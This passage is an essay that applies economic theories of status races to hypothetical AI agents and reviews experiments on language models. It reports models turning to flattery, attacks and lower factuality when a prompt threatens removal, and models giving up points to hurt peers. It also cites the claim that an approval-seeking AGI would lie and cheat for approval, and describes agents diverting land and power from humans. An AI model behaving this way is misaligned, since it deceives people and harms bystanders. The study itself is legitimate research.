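# Harm to Bystanders from Status Races among Artificial Agents

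## What a status race is, and who counts as a bystander

A status race is a contest in which each rival spends more to gain or keep rank because the others do. People run such races over houses, weddings and job titles, and economists have written about them since the nineteenth century. Artificial agents might one day run them too. Suppose two advanced AI agents each want to own a bigger computing cluster than the other. When one adds a building, its rival adds two. Neither agent wishes humans ill or cares what humans think of it. It seems possible that humans would still lose, because the clusters use land and electricity that people want for other purposes.

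How much people would lose, and how, depends on distinctions that people don't usually make when they talk about status. Here, an agent wants rank if it reliably acts to raise its rank and gives up other things to do so, whether or not it feels anything.

### Rank and the goods that confer it

Status, or rank, is an agent's standing relative to others, as they or some audience judge it. An agent's reference group is the set of agents against whom it measures its own standing. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, recounts that the soprano Maria Callas demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-best-paid singer. Her reference group was the singers of that company, not bankers or film stars. The demand concerned only her relative pay, so an opera house could have met it at almost any level of fees. But if two singers in the same company had both made this demand,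 no pair of fees could have satisfied them.

Most wants are only partly about status. People like a large house partly for the room and partly because it is larger than the neighbours'. The economist Robert Frank separates these motives with two thought experiments in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005). In the first, a person chooses between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the second house, giving up space to have more than their neighbours. In the other, the choice is between four weeks of vacation a year while others get six and two weeks while others get one. Most people choose the four weeks, even though others get more.

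Frank concludes that housing is a positional good and vacation time a nonpositional one. People value a positional good mainly for how their share compares with other people's. The difference is one of degree, since Frank grants that absolute house size and relative vacation time also matter. Frank bases a theory of positional arms races on this difference, in which spending shifts toward the goods where comparison matters most.

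Choosing the better-ranked house, though, means giving up a quarter of one's floor space, while choosing the better-ranked vacation means giving up half of one's time off. That difference, rather than the nature of the good, may explain some of the gap between the answers. The questions are also hypothetical, but Frank cites behavioural evidence as well, including a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, who found that a woman whose sister's husband out-earned her own husband was 16 to 25 percent more likely than others to seek paid work.

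Frank argues that rivals are typically as local as a sister's husband, and he offers an evolutionary reason. In a famine or the search for a mate, it helped to have more than the people nearby, and the wealth of distant strangers made no difference. Artificial agents have no such ancestry, so this argument does not apply to them without further support. But for them too, one has to know whom the rivals compare themselves with to know whom a status race involves.

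### Veblen, Keynes and Hirsch on relative wants

Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth mainly to rank well against those they consider their peers. He called this "a race for reputability on the basis of an invidious comparison", using "invidious" as a technical term for rating people by worth. No general rise in wealth could end such a race, because people soon get used to each new level and start comparing themselves from there.

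Wealth that nobody sees earns no esteem, so its owner has to display it. Veblen called spending meant to show others one's standing "conspicuous consumption". It works only if the spending goes beyond need: "In order to be reputable it must be wasteful." He used "waste" narrowly, for spending that "does not serve human life or human well-being on the whole", even when the spender gets exactly what he wanted. That definition fits the AI case fairly well, because a cluster that an agent builds for show could be worth its full cost to its owner and still do nothing for any human being.

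Veblen also noticed that the form of display depends on who sees it. In a small community, conspicuous idleness impresses people about as well as expensive goods do, since gossip spreads word of both. In a city, goods work better because strangers can judge only by what they see. So the resource a status race consumes depends partly on what its audience can observe. For example, two agents that could inspect each other's accounts might not need buildings to display their wealth.

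In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from needs that satisfy the desire for superiority. He supposed that people a century later might be eight times better off, and thought that absolute needs might soon be met. Needs of the second kind "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes made this remark in passing and gave no data for it, and he still concluded that humanity could come within sight of solving its economic problem in a hundred years.

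Fred Hirsch was less hopeful, arguing in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that once growth has fed and housed people, they start to want things that growth cannot multiply. The book introduced the term "positional good" for such things. In *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, an essay on the book, his son Donald Hirsch gives as examples the shiniest car on the block, the qualification that leads to a top job, and access to an empty beach.

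Hirsch's term covers different kinds of goods, which has caused confusion since. According to Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, Hirsch never defined it clearly. The closest passage describes goods that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. Tyssedal reconstructs the idea as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Frank's idea is instead about comparison with others. A stretch of seashore is in fixed supply, but people may want it only for the swimming. People constantly compare houses, even though more can be built. Both ideas apply at the top of any ranking, because there is only one first place. Tyssedal suggests keeping the term "positional goods" while also calling Frank's kind "comparative goods" and Hirsch's "fixed supply goods".

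Frank's idea explains why an agent might want more land than it can use just because its rival has more. Hirsch's explains why people outside the race should mind. If nobody can make more land, an acre that one agent holds for status is an acre that nobody can farm. Anyone who wanted to farm it loses out, even if they don't care about rank.

Keynes and Hirsch did not show that status-seeking must grow with wealth, since a want can have no ceiling and still take a constant or shrinking share of what people spend. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, makes this point in reply to Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth*. Because status cannot rise on average, ordinary consumption may lose its appeal faster than status does as people get richer. But prices also change, and their effect may more than offset that shift. The paper concludes that there is no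 reason in advance to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. Likewise, if AI makes everything cheap, that abundance would not by itself end status races or intensify them.

### Rivals, judges and bystanders

Two members of a village sailing club are each determined to have the grandest house in the village. They are rivals, meaning members of the reference group who compete for rank. The other club members, who compare the two houses, are judges. A judge is anyone whose regard confers rank, whether or not that person competes for it. A retired teacher who lives nearby does not belong to the club and has no opinion about houses. She is a bystander, someone who is neither rival nor judge but whom the race can still affect. The builders' lorries wake her at six, and when her roof leaks, the only roofer in the village wants double the usual rate because both rivals are bidding for his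 time.

The roofer is a bystander as well, and he is having an excellent year. Nothing in the definition requires bystanders to suffer.

One person can hold both of the first two roles, since rivals often judge each other. In Veblen's example of the costly feast, the host invites the competitor with whom he wants to compare himself. The guest helps him consume more wealth than he could alone, and also witnesses the consumption. Two AI agents could likewise run a status race without an outside audience, each judging the other.

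A bystander can also stop being one. If the two householders began trying to impress the teacher, she would become a judge, and might have to turn down invitations and tours of their houses. The AI question as posed rules this out because the agents compare themselves only with one another and do not care what humans think. Humans are therefore neither rivals nor judges, so every human is a bystander by stipulation. That stipulation could fail in practice, and agents that did want human admiration would burden people in a different way, mostly by taking up their attention.

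### Why "zero-sum" describes only the rivals

People often call status competition zero-sum, meaning that whatever one rival gains, the other loses. Hirsch used the label too, and *A Losing Game* (Drissen, 2023) quotes Hirsch's line "what winners win, losers lose". Strictly, a game is zero-sum when its players' payoffs add up to zero. This definition leaves out what the players spend on the contest and everyone who isn't playing, so the label can make status competition sound harmless to bystanders.

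A small calculation shows how much this omits. Suppose that moving up in rank is worth $R$ to the winner and that moving down costs the loser the same $R$. Each rival uses up resources worth $c$ on the contest. The rivals' combined result is

$$(R - c) + (-R - c) = -2c.$$

The prize cancels out between the rivals, leaving only their spending. With $R = 10$ and $c = 3$, the winner gains 7 and the loser loses 13, so together they lose 6. If $e$ is the net effect on everybody else, the total for the whole community is $-2c + e$. The contest for rank does not determine whether $e$ is positive or negative. If the race deprives the neighbours of sleep and clean air worth 2, the total is −8. If the rivals compete by paying for a clinic worth 20 to its patients, the total is +14. Veblen thought that the urge behind workmen's extravagance also led American millionaires to found colleges, hospitals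 and museums, so status races can benefit bystanders in practice.

The label "zero-sum" fits loosely even between the rivals. Tyssedal notes that Hirsch called positional competition zero-sum but treated it throughout as wasteful, which makes it negative-sum. Hirsch's best-known image illustrates the waste: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Drissen would call most real competitions "win-lose" instead, meaning that one party can gain only if another loses, but the two amounts need not match. This description is safer because it reflects the fact that nobody rises in rank unless somebody else falls, without assuming anything about the sum.

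### Two ways for costs to travel

Economists call an effect on a third party an externality. A direct externality is a harm or benefit that reaches a third party physically. The lorries that wake the teacher cause one, and so would smoke from a rival's generator or a fire that spreads to a neighbour's field.

A price externality, which economists usually call a "pecuniary externality", is a cost or benefit that reaches a third party through a changed market price. The roofer's doubled rate is an example, because the teacher pays more and the roofer earns more.

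Nobody gains the sleep that the teacher loses, but the roofer receives the extra money she pays for her roof. In a textbook market, buyers' losses from a higher price equal sellers' gains, so many economists hesitate to count a price externality as a loss to society. They may be right about the total, but the teacher is still worse off, because she buys roofing and has none to sell. How people fare when rivals bid up a price depends on what they own and what they have to buy. Advanced AI agents, unlike the village rivals, might not need a human roofer.

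### What kinds of evidence exist

Status races among superhuman AI agents are hypothetical. No one has observed one, or built such an agent and found that it cares about rank. The available evidence comes from related cases. Economists have measured how people spend, work and feel when those around them get richer, so there is data on the human side of the mechanism. The history of aristocratic rivalry shows what happened to people who lived near powerful competitors, but those competitors depended on the labour of the people around them, and AI agents may not. Researchers have also begun to run experiments that study AI agents directly, but only at present levels of ability and in settings the researchers designed.

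Each of these supports a conclusion about superhuman agents only as far as the resemblance holds. The resemblance is fairly good for the later steps, because a shortage of land or electricity raises prices no matter who is buying. It is weakest at the first step, which requires an artificial agent to want rank at all.

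## Whether artificial agents would seek rank, and against whom

An artificial agent could come to want rank in at least two ways. Its designers could give it the drives that make people want rank, or it could learn to want it in training, from human writing or from contests that reward winning. In both cases, what happens to humans depends on whether the agent competes with them as rivals or competes only with other machines, leaving humans as bystanders.

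### Copying human social drives into a machine

Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* examines what copying human drives into brain-like AGI would involve. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that learns as the human brain does. Its programmers build in a reward function that scores what happens to the system, and the system learns to pursue whatever scores well. Humans have an innate reward function, in which eating when hungry scores well and injury scores badly. Byrnes holds that several other innate rewards concern other people.

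He describes four of these. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you. It feels good to believe that people you like or admire think well of you, and bad to believe that they don't. Both rewards reverse towards enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights.

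Approval Reward turns into something like status-seeking in steps. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, whose friends admire wine experts. When Bob says something clever about wine, his friends feel warmly towards him, and he notices and finds this rewarding. Soon he enjoys just imagining their reaction, even when he is alone. Eventually he takes pride in being a connoisseur. Byrnes calls this the "person-first" pathway because it starts from people whose regard Bob wants. In the alternative "desire-first" pathway, Bob already loves wine and comes to admire others who share his taste.

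Byrnes expects the person-first pathway to give an AGI a fairly conventional status drive, including a readiness to lie and cheat for approval, because approval depends on how the system comes across. Being honest and seeming honest both earn approval, but seeming honest is easier to learn.

An AGI with Approval Reward would not necessarily join a status race, because the members of a group can all think well of one another. Its wish for approval would become a wish for rank only if its judges based their approval on comparisons, for instance if a group of tasters admired only the best among them.

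Byrnes denies that status as such could be an innate human goal. He argues that the brain learns its concepts from scratch, so they begin as unlabelled patterns. The genome cannot attach a reward to the pattern that will come to mean "my colleagues rate me above Jun" in an adult's brain, because it cannot specify in advance which pattern that will be. It can only attach rewards to something cruder. On his account, Approval Reward is crude enough, and it gives rise to status-seeking as well as other behaviours, such as following norms, seeking credit and avoiding blame. Byrnes does not think these other behaviours are secretly means to status. People sometimes stand up for a principle while expecting everyone to scorn them for it, and some care how a cartoon character would judge them.

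Other writers on brain-like AGI think a general drive to gain influence and keep options open is enough to produce a wish for status, because rank is useful to anyone who lives among others. If they are right, any capable learner in a social setting might seek rank, even one built without social drives.

Byrnes's argument is also weaker for machines than for brains, because the obstacle he describes applies to genomes and not to programmers. A programmer can feed an agent's leaderboard position, which is already a number, directly into the reward function. Status could therefore be quite easy to install as a goal in an artificial agent even if it cannot be an innate goal in humans.

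Byrnes lists status-seeking, along with bloodlust and teenage angst, among the human traits that an AGI probably shouldn't have. He would omit Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, most simply by fixing the system's innate friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". He also sees no use for a separate human drive to feel feared. His one reservation is that people may understand each other's feelings partly by briefly simulating them. If so, a system with no capacity for spite might simulate people badly, so it might need spite at a very low level or only during training.

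Byrnes most wants to keep Approval Reward, although he thinks human status-seeking grows from it. Sympathy Reward alone would push a powerful system to maximise pleasure regardless of what people wanted, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counteracts this by making the system care about norms, other people's preferences and its own self-image.

### Who falls inside the moral circle

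An AGI that wanted human approval would treat humans as judges, and Byrnes thinks a superintelligence that craved human admiration would be a separate disaster. Humans would be bystanders to a status race only if the AGI directed its social drives at other machines. Byrnes discusses a closely related problem in terms of the "moral circle", the set of beings that trigger an agent's social drives.

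Byrnes thinks that people recognise fellow humans partly through innate detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members but not to bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ over cases in between, such as flies and bees. Whom people care about also depends on their motives. Someone who regards bees as little automatons may start to care about them once friends do, and people shut out another person's suffering when attending to it is too unpleasant.

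An AGI could care about the welfare of too few things or too many. It could exclude humans and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, or it could include teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare that might have gone to people. Byrnes thinks designers have some control over what the system includes, since they could use ordinary machine-learning classifiers to detect faces and voices. They could even choose the individuals whose approval the system wants.

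Faithfully copying the detectors humans use to recognize other people would make a status race among AI agents less likely, because AI agents have no faces or gaits to detect. By default, an agent with these detectors would respond socially to people and treat another AI much as people treat ordinary software. It would respond socially to other AIs only if its detectors also responded to anything that converses, or if it had learned its social responses among machines.

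Byrnes considers a case in which AGIs grow up together in a simulation, cooperating from positions of similar power. He presumes they would develop some sort of social instincts towards one another. If developers then trained a system with the same reward function among humans, it might treat the humans as part of its in-group, as an out-group, or as things to which social instincts do not apply. Byrnes says he has no idea which, and that nobody can tell in advance.

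Humans might become the AGI's judges or even rivals if it saw them as part of its in-group, and its enemies if it saw them as an out-group. They would be bystanders in the full sense only if the system's social instincts did not apply to them, and then the AGI would have no sympathy for them either. But an AGI could in principle leave humans out of its reference group and still keep them in its moral circle, as people care about their dogs without competing with them for status.

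### Learning rank from text and from contests

Most current AI agents run on large language models, which lack the human reward function. These models learn by predicting human text, which is full of people's concern with rank. A model that predicts how a person will write to a superior, or talk about a neighbour's new car, has to represent how people respond to status. An agent built on that model may respond the same way.

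Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, offer a theory of how this would work. On their account, an agent asks in effect what a person like itself does in a situation like this one, and completes the pattern. Let $a_s$ be some act that signals status, $c$ the context, and $m_s$ the agent's memories of seeing others perform or talk about such acts. Their conjecture is that

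$$p(a_s \mid c, m_s) > p(a_s \mid c),$$

so that exposure to status signals makes an agent more likely to produce them. No wish to outrank anyone appears in the formula. The agent buys the watch because people like it buy such watches. It can look exactly like a status-seeker and would still stop if the convention changed.

Training in contests is a more direct route to rank-seeking. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself and receives reward for winning. If two agents score $x_i$ and $x_j$ and the first receives a reward of $x_i - x_j$, its objective is relative, because lowering its rival's score by a point raises its reward as much as gaining a point. A system trained this way need not want standing anywhere else, and a chess program that learned by self-play shows no sign of seeking rank outside chess. An agent seems more likely to develop a general wish for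 rank if it trains on many contests that have little in common except that somebody wins. This is an inference from how learning generalises, and testing it would require experiments on agents during training. The experiments described below all change the input to finished models.

### Whom a superhuman agent would compare itself with

*A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), by the psychologist Leon Festinger, is the standard account of how people choose whom to compare themselves with. Festinger argued that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that when they can't test an ability directly, they compare themselves with others. They are less likely to compare themselves with someone as the gap in ability grows, so a beginner at chess compares himself with other beginners rather than with masters. This effect is stronger when people far above or below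 them also seem different in other ways consistent with the gap.

Frank's evidence that people compare locally, such as the women who responded to the incomes of their sisters' husbands, fits this theory. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), he also cited pay as evidence. Within a firm, wages tend to vary less than workers' productivity does, so the best workers earn less than they contribute and the weakest earn more. Frank argues that the best workers accept lower pay in return for ranking high among the colleagues they see every day, while the weakest receive extra pay for ranking low. This evidence is indirect, because firms may compress wages for other reasons, such as to avoid conflict among workers.

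An agent far more capable than humans would probably stop comparing itself with them if it chose its comparisons as people do. Besides the gap in ability, humans would differ from it in kind, being slower and impossible to copy. Chess offers a rough parallel. Every strong engine now beats every grandmaster, so games against grandmasters cannot show which engine is better, and developers test their engines against each other. Similarly, an agent that wanted to know how good it was would learn more by comparing itself with its peers.

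This inference has weak points. In Festinger's theory, people compare themselves with one another because they lack an objective test. An AI agent may have benchmarks and exact measurements of its own performance, so it might have little need for social comparison. Frank's explanation of local comparison, as the last section noted, rests on an evolutionary past that machines don't share. A system that learned about status from human writing might also adopt human reference groups, and keep comparing itself with people long after it had clearly surpassed them. An agent could also rank itself by wealth instead of capability, and as long as humans own most of the land and money, it would find plenty of humans near its own level or above it.

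### A single AI, or designers who leave the drive out

A status race needs at least two rivals, and there may be only one superintelligence. Byrnes mostly has "singletons" in mind, meaning single AI systems powerful enough to control what happens in the world. A singleton could compare itself with its own past or with imagined rivals, but no actual rival would be trying to outdo it. It could still be very dangerous to humans for reasons unrelated to status.

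The objection is sound if a singleton arises quickly. But in the scenario Byrnes assumes, once one group has built brain-like AGI, many others can probably follow within a year or two, and perhaps within months. Several systems could therefore coexist for a while, each with reason to watch the others. It is unclear how long that period would last or how much a race could consume during it. A single developer might also run many copies of one system, and it is unclear whether the copies would see one another as rivals or as the same agent.

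The other objection is that designers could leave out the drive for rank. An AI can be good at engineering without caring about rank, and one that didn't care wouldn't compete for it. This option deserves discussion later as a safeguard, but it is less convincing as a prediction that agents won't seek rank. Byrnes's plan retains Approval Reward, and language models acquire human patterns that nobody chose to put in. An agent with quite different goals might also pursue high rank if it found that rank brought it customers, allies or computing power.

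### Deference and imitation in language models

Several research groups have put language models in situations that involve rank. These experiments can show that agents want rank, in the sense used here, only if the agents can gain it and must give something up to do so. Much of the published evidence does not meet that test, although it shows how readily models respond to cues about standing.

Barkett (2026) adapted a classic sociology experiment in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. Two model instances separately rated the sentiment of the same film review on a scale from 0 to 1. Each then received its partner's credentials and both ratings, and could revise its own rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. In some conditions the prompts described one model as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior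 trainee".

| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Labels (GPT-4.1-nano / partner) | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second GPT-4.1-nano | Senior / junior | 24% | 59% |
| A second GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior / junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior / senior | 77% | 74% |

When the two models were identical, the one labeled junior deferred in 59% of trials and the one labeled senior in only 24%. But when the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo was labeled senior, both models deferred about three-quarters of the time and no hierarchy appeared. Barkett concludes that actual capability overrides status cues.

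The table suggests a less interesting explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo moved towards its partner in 74% to 78% of trials whatever label it carried, so it seems hardly to have reacted to the labels at all. GPT-4.1-nano, the stronger model, also deferred to this weaker partner 76% of the time under equal labels, which is odd if capability decides who gives way. Two copies of one model will often give the same rating, and then there is nothing to defer to. Different models disagree more often, and that alone could raise both rates. As Barkett describes the procedure, each model saw its partner's credentials and rating, and neither learned which system the partner ran on. (The methods section gives 50 trials per condition and the results section about 498. The reported margins of error fit the larger number.)

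These doubts do not undermine the comparison between identical models, but it measures deference. No model could win promotion or lose its title, so none had an opportunity to seek rank. The experiment shows that a line in a prompt can make a model behave according to its assigned rank.

Cross and colleagues built a simulated society of 50 agents on the language model Gemma-3-27B. Each agent had the life story of an invented Los Angeles resident, and some had far more cash than others. For five simulated days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In the social condition, each agent also went on a first date every day. It saw one item its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two talked for 80 turns. Agents in the control condition had only the market.

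Status goods made up about 35% of purchases with dates, against 21% without them, and their share of bids rose from about 12% to 31%. The effect was smaller for invented brands, which rose from 18% to 29% of purchases. The model could not have seen these brands in its training data, so the agents were not just repeating what it had learned about real brands such as Chanel.

Cross and colleagues also held prices at their starting level to test whether the agents wanted status goods because they were growing more expensive. The share of status goods in purchases rose further, to 48%. The researchers take this as evidence against the theory that costliness makes a good prestigious. The result is evidence that rising prices did not drive the demand, but a Rolex at its starting price is still expensive, so the test did not remove the cost of signalling status. Goods also sell better when they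 are cheaper, whether or not they confer status.

The results outside the market look similar. Agents chose a large public donation over an anonymous one or none 35% of the time in the social condition and 26% in isolation, and they shared politically outraged videos 42% of the time in the social condition and 29% in isolation. Local habits mattered too. Agents with personas from Kerala in India overwhelmingly ordered coffee with cow's milk, while the Los Angeles agents leaned towards oat milk and black coffee, and chose black coffee more often in the social condition.

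The agents gave up money for status goods, so this study comes closer than Barkett's to meeting the definition of wanting rank. But Cross and colleagues explain the behaviour as learned convention, and the design supports that explanation. The architecture prompts each agent to ask what a person like itself would do, and the persona is a human being on a date. The experiment also changes two things at once, since agents on dates both see other people's possessions and know that others see theirs. Imitation requires only the first, while status-seeking requires the second. A condition in which agents could see others' possessions without anyone seeing theirs would help to separate imitation from status-seeking. Imitation is enough to explain the current results.

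### Rivalry when the prompt asks for it

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates among language models with debates in which the prompt said that only one could win and that the platform would remove the loser. The main group was Gemini-2.5-Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude-Opus-4. Another language model rated their contributions for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and attacks on opponents, and the researchers combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score.

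On a task that asked for persuasive essays, the threat raised this score from 0.27 to 1.18. The factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the share of debates that drifted off topic rose from about 15% to 81%, even though the prompt also told the models to put the task first. On questions with a definite answer, the effect was much smaller, a rise from 0.07 to 0.19. Contests over matters of opinion apparently leave more room for posturing, and rank is often a matter of opinion too.

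Ma and colleagues report that without the threat of removal, the models boasted a little but otherwise hardly seemed competitive. The rivalry came from the prompt, and boasting to avoid removal does not show that a model wants to rank first for its own sake. The models differed under the same pressure, with Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4 boasting most and Claude-Opus-4 using the most inflammatory language, so something in their training affects how they compete. The study shows that two sentences in a prompt can get capable models to show the full range of status rivalry.

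*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models would give up points to hold down a rival. Each of eight models chose among four options that assigned points to itself and to a peer. It then learned whether it was ahead or behind, narrowly or by a lot, and could change its choice. After that it saw the peer's supposed move, which the researchers had scripted, and could change again. The 56 pairings and 16 situations produced 896 conversations for each set of payoffs.

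One set of payoffs shows what such choices can reveal. Suppose an agent values its own points $x$ and also its lead over the peer's points $y$, with a weight $\beta$ on the lead:

$$U = x + \beta(x - y).$$

An agent with $\beta = 0$ places no weight on rank. The larger $\beta$ is, the more of its own points the agent will give up for a bigger lead. Comparing the four options shows the range of $\beta$ in which each is best.

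| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | β is below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | β is between 0.2 and 2 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | β is between 2 and 3 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | β is above 3 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that, under these payoffs, Llama-4-Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that penalised its opponent heavily and lowered its own score. By the formula above, this implies a strong concern for relative position. Mistral-Small stayed cooperative throughout. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B and gave ethical reasons for it, even though B gives the chooser one point less than A and the peer six points less.

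Of the behavior in these experiments, this comes closest to a wish for rank, because the models gave up some of their own payoff and gained only a better relative position. But that interpretation is shaky. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this set of payoffs as one where scoring more also widens the lead, but in their reported numbers the lead grows as the model's own score falls. Under another set of payoffs, Mistral-Small and Claude-3.7-Sonnet both consistently chose option B, yet the researchers call the first model cooperative and the second covertly competitive. Their measure of how much a model puts itself first also rises when the model takes fewer points than it could.

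The set-up also encourages competition. The system prompt describes a 100-point evaluation, and the model learns in later turns who is winning. A model that reads this as a game will reasonably infer that it should try to win. Some of the hostile choices also look like retaliation. In the transcript the researchers highlight, a Qwen model gave up four points to hurt its opponent only after the opponent had made an aggressive move. To show a stable wish for rank, a model would have to make the same sacrifices when nobody had mentioned a contest and its peer had not provoked it.

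Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. On one, scored from 1 to 7, averages ranged from 4.73 to 6.73. When asked about another model being more intelligent, Gemini-2.0-Flash called the idea "infuriating". These are self-reports on items that presuppose envy, and the researchers acknowledge that models may describe emotions they don't have. The models also mostly denied being envious when asked directly. Their point-allocation choices deserve more weight than either kind of statement.

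### Unequal regard on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there, and the votes add up to a public score called karma. If agents wanted rank, Moltbook would be an obvious place for them to seek it.

In Moltbook's first twelve days, a few accounts received nearly all the upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied some 15,000 accounts active in that period and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for number of posts, so differences in how much agents posted cannot account for the concentration of upvotes. Accounts that joined early had more upvotes, but they had also had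 more time to collect them. Price and colleagues draw no conclusions about what the agents intended, partly because the platform did little to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the network for 40 days and collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. It too found karma highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient reported as 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in another. But the votes carried very little information. A post's length barely predicted its upvotes (correlation 0.063), and 97.3% of comments received none. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and had written four posts. Karma was almost unrelated to follower count (correlation 0.001).

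Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, report a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and interpret it as a sign that agents trust those with a good record. Limits on data access left them with 3,050 posts instead of the planned 10,000, so the larger study deserves more weight. Even if 0.43 were right, it would describe whom agents follow without showing that any agent was trying to gain followers.

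Instructions explain much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook. A typical agent fetched a checklist from the site's server about every 30 minutes and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced changes to the instructions through archived copies and found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. An agent that votes because voting is on its checklist is not showing regard in any ordinary sense, so the scores are a poor measure of standing.

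The agents also did not behave as status-seekers would be expected to. In 91.4% of threads, the original poster never returned to comment. Downvoting is the easiest way to lower a rival, but posts received less than 1% as many downvotes as upvotes, and comments received almost none. A steep hierarchy had formed, but the agents gave no sign of wanting to climb it. They also kept no memory between sessions, so an agent that did want karma could hardly have kept pursuing it.

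## How rivalry raises spending while ranks stay the same

If later AI agents, unlike those on Moltbook, seek rank, and each can improve its chances by spending more, they may all spend heavily and still finish in the order in which they started. Economists have worked out when this happens and roughly how much the rivals spend.

### Frank's positional arms race

Frank compares status spending to a military arms race. Two rival countries divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Each moves resources into weapons because falling behind in weapons could end its independence, while falling behind in consumption might only be uncomfortable. Because both do this, the military balance stays the same, neither country becomes safer, and both have less left for consumption.

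In this theory, rivalry distorts spending only when relative position matters more in one domain than in others. If the two countries cared as much about relative consumption as about relative strength, the pain of consuming less than the rival would exactly offset the appeal of having more weapons, and there would be no arms race.

A small model shows how the condition works. Many identical agents each have 12 units of resources to divide between display, $d$, and everything else, $m$. Each agent's utility is

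$$\log d + \log m + a\log\frac{d}{\bar d} + b\log\frac{m}{\bar m},$$

where $\bar d$ and $\bar m$ are the averages among its rivals, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much it cares about its relative amount of each. An agent cannot change the averages by itself, so it does best to spend

$$d = 12 \times \frac{1+a}{2+a+b}.$$

Agents that don't care about relative position ($a = b = 0$) spend 6 units on display. Agents that care equally about their relative position in both domains ($a = b = 1$) also spend 6. But agents that compare themselves only on display ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) each spend 8 and have 4 left for everything else. Nobody gets ahead, since everyone spends the same amount, and all would be better off if they could agree to spend 6 instead.

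Rivalry can raise spending even when no one is envious. Frank points out that a middle-income family has to keep up with local spending on houses or send its children to below-average schools.

Frank also argues that spending at the top spreads downwards in an "expenditure cascade". When the richest people build bigger houses, those just below them come to expect bigger houses too, and so on. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income rose only about 15 percent over roughly the same period. That fits a cascade, but cheaper mortgages or changes in what builders offered could also have contributed.

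Frank's condition may not make AI agents safer. An agent that cared equally about its rank in everything it owned would have no reason to favour one possession over another, but it could still want more of all of them. People who want more of everything can work longer hours and lose leisure. An agent might instead take land and electricity that it would otherwise have left to humans. If it doesn't count what it leaves to humans when it compares itself with its rivals, the race will draw on those resources.

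### Do some goods escape comparison?

Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional goods are scarce but argue that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. They think his argument for extensive market failure depends on several shaky assumptions: that comparisons of happiness over time are useful, that winner-take-all markets are widespread, that voluntary arrangements fail to correct the problem, and that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the activities he wants to tax.

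The evidence mostly supports Frank's assumption about leisure. The economist Robin Hanson had criticised one of Frank's books for giving no data on which goods are more positional, but in *Mea Culpa* he reports finding four articles that do. One surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not. Another found that houses and cars were more positional than goods usually considered nonpositional. Respondents chose between imaginary societies, so the surveys share the weakness of Frank's own thought experiments. The surveys support his ordering of the goods, but they don't measure the resulting waste.

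All but one of the other objections matter less for a race among AI agents. Harm to bystanders consists of lost land, power and time, so detecting it doesn't require comparing happiness across decades. Contests for first place are winner-take-all by definition. The doubts about government apply to remedies such as taxes and caps, not to whether the race would occur.

Rivals who overspend by their own standards have a reason to agree to a voluntary truce, and software agents might find it easier than people do to check compliance. But rivals would bargain over the burdens that fall on them. They might agree to stop building the most expensive kind of computing cluster and compete instead over something that does them little harm but seriously harms humans.

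### What happens when the rivals get richer

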